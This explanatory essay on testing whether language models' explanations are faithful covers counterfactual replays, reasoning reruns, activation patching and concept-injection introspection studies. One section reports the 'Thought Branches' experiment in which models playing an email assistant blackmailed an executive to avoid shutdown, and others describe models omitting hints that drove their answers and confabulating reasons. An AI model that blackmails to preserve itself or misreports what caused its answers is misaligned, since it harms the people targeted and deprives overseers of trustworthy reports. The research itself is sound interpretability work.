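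In the two-option example, suppose the draws were 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. With the hint, the totals are 0.39 for A and −0.22 for B, so the run answers A. Without the hint, the totals are −0.02 and 0.19, so it answers B. The hint was therefore a but-for cause of the answer A. If the draw for A had been 1.5, the run would have answered A with or without the hint. Over all possible draws, a third of the A answers depend on the hint. In the four-option example, the run that answered B had about a 77% chance of still answering B, and would otherwise have answered D.

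### What the replays found

Chatzi and colleagues saved the state of the random number generator at every step so they could replay a text with one part changed. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model generate the rest again. With new random draws, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the old draws, it matched the original until the captain sighted the island. Then Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily.

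The researchers repeated the comparison with answers to 2,000 prompts from real conversations, changing one token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. In both models they tested, the rest of the text stayed closer to the original when they reused the original random draws than when they made new ones. Reusing the draws also kept the text closer with a sampler that lines the tokens up and picks one using a single random number, though less so than with the Gumbel-max method.

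In another test, Llama generated census records for 114 people with an income. The median income was the same for men and women. But when the researchers changed the sex in each record and replayed the rest, most of the men's incomes fell or stayed the same, and most of the women's rose or stayed the same. The replay showed that sex influenced income, which could not be seen by comparing the medians.

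The average change in these records doesn't depend on which sampler the researchers replay, but the changes to individual records do. Suppose ten women's incomes run from $30,000 to $120,000 in steps of $10,000, and changing their sex produces incomes from $40,000 to $130,000 in the same steps. Every income may have risen by $10,000, or nine may have stayed the same while the lowest rose from $30,000 to $130,000.

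*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to texts whose random draws nobody saved. For each token, it generates random values under which the model would have chosen that token, then replays those values. Many values fit the same text, so the result is a range of possible alternatives. For the run that answered A, this method would give B in a third of the replays and A in the rest.

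The researchers used this method to see what else changes when a model is edited. After an edit meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, they replayed 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris. About 55% now placed it in Rome, and 45% still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed, such as in one sentence where the founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and the founding date moved back by 200 years.

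A replay can also be wrong because the probabilities are wrong. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and used records that left out blood glucose to estimate how the illness progressed. The replays implied that about 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under a computer-learned treatment policy. But that policy was worse than the simulated doctors' policy, partly because it stopped treating patients whose glucose was dangerously low. Researchers who can run a language model themselves don't have this problem, since they can read its probabilities directly.

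### A fact about the model or a convention of the sampler?

If a system uses Gumbel-max sampling and its operator has saved the random draws, there is a fact about what the system would have written without the hint. Anyone with access can find it by removing the hint and rerunning the system with the same draws. Researchers can then observe the second potential response, which Holland said nobody could observe in a person.

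But this fact is about the model and the sampler together. The operator could switch to a sampler that lists the more probable option first, and people reading the answers could not notice, because every probability would stay the same. Yet in the two-option example, the share of A answers that depended on the hint would rise from a third to all of them. It would be strange if a software detail that changes nothing the model calculates could determine whether the model's explanation gives the reason for its answer.

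If the system used a different sampler, a Gumbel-max replay describes an imagined run. Ravfogel and colleagues defend using Gumbel-max with the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human decisions, in which each option has a fixed appeal plus independent random noise. They show that, with more than two options, only Gumbel noise makes Thurstone's model match a language model's probabilities. But they describe using this model as an appeal to precedent, and accept that other samplers also satisfy counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues note that Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal have questioned that condition, arguing that researchers must justify it for each application.

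The convention is easiest to see when no sampler produced the text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to generate alternative versions of student writing, and finds that this method can control how closely a new text resembles the original. The method may be useful, but students don't write by adding random numbers to a language model's scores.

Even with the right sampler, a replay matches each word with its original random draw only while the two texts stay aligned, because each draw is tied to a position in the text. If the model writes one extra word near the start of its reasoning, the replay samples each later word with the draw that the original run used for the following word, and the rest of the text may differ for that reason alone.

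Replays also reveal but-for causes that, like the instruction to pick an option, nobody would expect to find in an explanation. When Chatzi and colleagues deleted the word "trusty" from the description of Lyra's ship, only the end of the story changed, leaving her "forever lost at sea" instead of "forever haunted by the what-ifs".

None of these choices affects the probabilities or the bounds. If a hint raises the chance of A from 2% to 95%, at least 93 of every 95 A answers depended on the hint under any sampler. With the rise from 40% to 60%, at least 20 of every 60 did. The sampler determines whether more than 20 did, and which ones.

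### Rerunning the reasoning from the middle

Researchers can also ask how much one step of a model's reasoning affected its answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model continue its reasoning 100 times from just before a given sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. When the model started from before the sentence, it often wrote much the same sentence again, so they counted only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning.

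Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 pieces of reasoning about ten difficult maths problems. Half of the pieces reached the right answer. Earlier researchers had stopped a model partway through its reasoning and forced it to answer at once, and by that measure calculations mattered most. When Bogdan and colleagues let the model carry on, the most influential sentences were those that set out a plan or went back over an earlier step. A calculation may contain the answer and still make little difference, because an earlier plan has already ensured that the model will do that calculation.

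The researchers chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because a sentence can't change the result much if the model nearly always gives the same answer. The findings may not apply to easier problems.

*Thought Branches* used the same approach to test a stated reason. Four models played an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. When a model blackmailed him, its reasoning sometimes included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A model may write a similar sentence again later, so the researchers kept rerunning the reasoning until the idea no longer appeared anywhere.

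Removing the sentences about survival made almost no difference to what the models did. The researchers measured the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and got about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, each about equally likely, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

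This is good evidence that writing the sentence did not cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because the emails about the shutdown were still in the prompt. A man may shout at his colleague because he is angry, even if he would have shouted without first thinking "I'm angry". The researchers say their method can't determine whether self-preservation influenced the models internally.

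They also ran each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 on which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each, they took one explanation that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, pasted longer and longer portions of it after the original question, and had the model finish the reasoning. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible.

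The gradual rise alone does not show that the hint was responsible. Reasoning that ends in C will usually lead towards C with or without a hint, so it should be compared with reasoning that reached C without one. The selection also does not establish that the hint changed each of the 40 answers. If the hint raised the chance of C from 30% to 41%, as few as 27% of the C answers could have depended on it. A difference between the two sets of runs is better evidence that the hint affected the reasoning. The word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often in the runs with a hint.

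*Thought Branches* argues that neither a single piece of reasoning nor an average over a handful of runs is enough to support claims about causes. In one of its examples, a model was deciding whether to interview job applicants, and 99% of the runs that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection. But the sentence had hardly any effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. Someone reading one explanation could easily think the sentence caused the rejection when it only announced it.

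Reruns can be informative about a single answer too, because they hold fixed everything the model had written up to that point. If 90 of 100 continuations reach an answer when a certain sentence is included, and only 10 of 100 do when it is left out, the probability of necessity is at least 0.89, whatever the sampler. But the explanations in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of one explanation this way would take about 14,400 continuations. And if a hint's influence is spread over dozens of sentences, it may be that no single sentence has so large an effect.

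## What do changes inside a model add?

Rerunning a model from the middle of its reasoning can test only the steps it wrote down, and much of the calculation behind an answer never appears as text. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called *activations*. Researchers with access to these numbers can change them during a run without changing the input.

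### Moving a state from one run to another

The usual method is *activation patching*. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with capital cities:

1. Run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and record its answer, France.
2. Run it on "Rome is the capital of" and save the activations at one layer for the word "Rome".
3. Run the Paris sentence again, but at that layer replace the activations for "Paris" with the saved ones.
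4. Check whether the answer changes, for instance to Italy.

If *x* is the Paris sentence, *x*′ is the Rome sentence, and *h* stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token *t*, the effect is

$$d\Big(M(x),\;M\big(x;\,h_{\ell,t}(x)\leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')\big)\Big)$$

where *M* is the model's output, the arrow marks the replacement, and *d* measures how much two outputs differ. If researchers compare the most probable next word in each run, the result does not depend on a sampler. A related method, *ablation*, removes a value instead of importing one, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs.

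Patching can test the steps between a question and its answer, which editing the input cannot do. Suppose a model explains that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the question changes the answer to Sacramento, but the same thing would happen if the model had memorised a capital for each city and never used the state.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this middle step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They built a simplified copy of the model out of *features*, units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features led to "Austin". Then, in the original model, they turned down the Texas features and turned up the California features from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas.

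A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer. The swap is therefore good evidence that the model's internal representation of the state affected its answer in this run, as such an explanation implies. However, the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps. The swap does not show whether the shortcut alone would have produced "Austin", so the representation of Texas may not have been a but-for cause of that answer. To find out, a researcher would have to suppress that representation without substituting another state's.

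### Carrying the 1

The same researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

Their tracing suggested that the model used a different method, with two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. The researchers traced the same answer that the model explained, so the comparison concerns one explanation of one answer.

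Part of the explanation seems to be right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. The carrying is doubtful because Lindsey and colleagues found no such step, but their tracing could have missed it. They say that the tracing gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does.

They also changed the memorised table in a prompt where the model had to predict the year of a journal volume, which again meant adding 36 to a number ending in 59. When they replaced "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This supports their account of the last digit, but it doesn't test the carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1.

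A sharper test would insert a pair that needs no carry, such as "ends in 1 plus ends in 2", into the run on 36 + 59. If the model adds by carrying, the tens should now add up to 8, giving 83. If it gets the tens from a rough estimate near 92, the answer should be 93. Researchers must first decide what inside the model would count as carrying, because a verbal explanation is much less detailed than a diagram of features.

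There is independent evidence that models need not add the way children do. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating it. This makes the schoolbook explanation less plausible for models in general, but it is not evidence about what Claude did in this run.

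Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes, and that its explanations imitate those in its training data. If so, the model explained its answer much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain theirs, by giving the reason anyone would expect.

### Inserting a concept

Researchers can also add a pattern to a model's activations and ask whether the model detects it. Lindsey (2026) did this with nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern during the run, and asked whether the model detected anything and, if so, what it was about.

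A run counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of runs. In 100 runs with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect a thought. Choosing the best setting afterwards somewhat inflates the 20%, but the difference between the two rates is large.

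The effect is large enough to support conclusions about single runs. After 100 runs without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Even at that rate, Tian and Pearl's lower bound gives a probability of at least 1 − 3/20, or 0.85, that a particular success depended on the insertion. The real probability is probably higher, since the model would rarely name the right word in a false alarm.

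Some failures are also clear from a single case. After Lindsey inserted the concept "ocean", the model said it detected no injected thought, then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The denial was false, and the remark about the ocean suggests that the concept was affecting what the model wrote.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the exchanged photographs. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had inserted the concept of bread into the model while it read the sentence, it more often said that it had meant to, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Inserting a different concept, or inserting the right one after the reply, did not have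 the same effect.

The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, not just on the conversation it could read. The answer was still false, because Lindsey had written the word whether or not he inserted the concept. When a model explains its output, it can draw on a real internal state and still be wrong about what produced that output.

### Noticing that something is odd

Replications in 2026 suggest that models can detect an inserted concept more readily than they can identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts by inserting them into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layer where detection was highest, 53.9% of Qwen's usable replies and 31.7% of Llama's reported detecting a thought. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. There were no false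 alarms in 80 runs without an insertion.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three quarters of the time. Both models named the right concept much more often if the researchers had first made them say the word in the conversation, but detection improved less. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then make up what it was, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people.

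An insertion can also make a model agree with false claims. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of usable replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the whole result. But the false answers show that an insertion can cause a correct "yes" that the model would not otherwise have given, even if the model has not recognised the insertion.

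Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raised a related objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* If a test includes only altered and unaltered runs, a model can answer correctly by detecting that something is unusual, without detecting that its activations were changed. They therefore added runs with unaltered activations and a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as changes to their activations too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish altered prompts from altered activations.

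This weakens the case for treating detection as the ability a model would need to explain a choice, though, as Singh and colleagues say, it does not show that models have no access to their own states. Someone who asks why a model preferred one applicant wants to know what influenced the choice, and a vague sense that something is odd doesn't identify that influence.

The results also depend on the model and the wording. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Llama-70B detected insertions with 75.2% accuracy without a background document, but only 37.9% after reading a document favourable to the idea that models can introspect. The same information helped Qwen-32B.

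*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that eight open models showed no ability to detect changes to their activations. Their answers scored 0.5007 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Yet the activations of two of these models contained information about the changes that their answers did not reflect. A simple statistical classifier that read those activations detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in the other. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes was right in all 200 test runs.

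Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while Lederman and Mahowald's had 235 and 405 billion. Ferrara's result is strong evidence against assuming that every model can report a change to its activations, but it does not contradict the findings in larger models.

### Models with known weights

Instead of inserting a state for one run, researchers can train a lasting preference into a model.

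Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, assigned each of 100 characters one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. They gave each character random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character that followed these weights. The training examples never included the weights. In new conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it would weigh the five attributes when choosing for each character.

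Training did not teach the models the intended weights perfectly, so the researchers used another 50 choices per character to estimate the weights each model had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at .84 and .87. The models' reports correlated with the learned weights at .54 and .50, compared with .10 and −.01 for reports the models gave before this training. Since the intended weights were random, common beliefs about what people want in a flat could not explain much of the difference.

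The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. The models' reports for the other half improved to correlations of .74 and .75. Their reports about preferences that nobody had trained into them also improved, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

These results concern a general disposition. The researchers asked for the weights in separate conversations from the choices and averaged ten reports for each character, so they did not test whether a model could explain a particular choice. They also pooled all 500 attributes to calculate each correlation, so a correlation of about .5 could arise if a model reported perfectly for half of the characters and answered at random for the rest.

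Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. A model trained to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have learned from the same training, without introspecting, to say that Macbeth dislikes high ones.

Li and colleagues trained models to predict how a particular change would affect the output in a single case. In one task, the change was a patch like the one with Paris and Rome. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to predict what the answer would be without it. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right for changes made to the model Qwen3-8B.

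| Model making the prediction | Patched activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after the same training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Llama serves as a well-informed observer because it learned from the same examples of Qwen's behaviour. Qwen's 25-point advantage on the hints suggests that it used something about itself that Llama did not learn from the examples. Qwen may have worked out how it would answer without the hint, which Llama could not do as well because its knowledge is different.

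Li and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen to explain and left the other unchanged, so the explainer's predictions described an earlier version of itself. Each prediction concerns one case, but about one in six predictions about hints is wrong, and a user can find out which ones only by running the paired test.

### Averages inside the model

Changing activations can bring back the problem of group averages, most directly when researchers ablate a value by replacing it with its average. Suppose a unit in a model responds to politeness and has a value of 8 when the model reads a particular letter. If the unit's average over business letters is 7, replacing 8 with that average will probably change the output little. If its average over online arguments is 2, the replacement may change the output a lot. Both measurements are correct, but they compare the letter with different populations, just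 as the measured effect of a drug dose depends on whether it is compared with a lower dose or none.

An average can also be a value that never occurs. If the unit is at 0 for half of the inputs and at 10 for the other half, setting it to the average, 5, puts the model in a state that none of those inputs would produce.

The patterns that Lindsey inserted also depend on a population, because he made the pattern for "bread" by subtracting the average of his other words. If those words had all been foods, the subtraction would have removed much of what bread shares with other foods. Li and colleagues also used an average. They saved activations from a block of neighbouring layers and inserted their average at every layer in the block. The inserted value may not have matched any one layer of the run it came from.

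Researchers can avoid much of this by taking the replacement from a single run chosen for the question, such as the Rome sentence. To learn how much the choice matters, they can insert values from many runs one at a time and report the range of results.

Averages can also mislead researchers about a *circuit*, a set of parts that together produce some behaviour. Suppose a model answers half of its questions through route A and half through route B. Disabling A spoils half of the answers, so on average A seems to contribute half of each answer, but each answer actually comes through only one route.

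In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers inserted 500 concepts into the open model Gemma3-27B. The model detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time, with an average rate of 66.1%. It detected the other 258 less often, with an average rate of 8.8%. The average over all 500 was therefore about 37%, which describes neither group well.

The researchers traced detection to early features that respond to an insertion and suppress a set of later features. Without this suppression, the later features lead the model to answer "no". The early features varied by concept, but the later ones were largely the same. An average over many concepts would show the shared part of the circuit, but many of the early features it picked out might play no part in a given run.

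Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry. In one couplet, the model activated features for the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the line, and changing those features changed the ending. But they found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the rhymes in the others, or the method may have missed its plans. Either way, knowing that a model often plans its rhymes is not enough to confirm its explanation that it planned a particular one.

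The remedy is to trace the run in question, then test the result by intervening in that same run. But as Ferrara also notes, other parts of a model may compensate for one that researchers disable.

### States a model would not enter by itself

Even a value taken from one real run can be unnatural when inserted into another. In the Dallas experiment, the prompt named a city in Texas while the features represented California, a combination that ordinary text would rarely produce. Lindsey and colleagues had to insert features more strongly when they replaced Texas with a place that was not a US state, perhaps because those features fitted the calculation less naturally.

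Strong insertions can disrupt a model. When Lindsey inserted the concept "dust" too strongly, the model said it saw a speck of dust, and at still higher strengths its text often became garbled. He warns that it is unclear how his results apply to ordinary conditions. A model might detect an inserted concept because it doesn't belong, yet be unable to report the ordinary states that influence its choices. It might also be able to report an ordinary influence but fail to report an insertion because nothing in its training resembled one.

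Ferrara proposes three comparisons to separate these possibilities: unaltered runs, runs with random changes that disrupt the output by the same amount, and answers from a copy of the model that sees only the visible text. Matching the disruption is difficult, and he managed it in only one of his eight models. Singh and colleagues recommend adding evidence about how a model produces a report, because it could give the same correct answer whether or not it monitors its own states.

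To test a stated reason, researchers could take an internal state from an ordinary run and insert it into another run just strongly enough to change the model's choice. They could then ask the model to explain its choice and compare that explanation with those it gives when the same state arises from the text.
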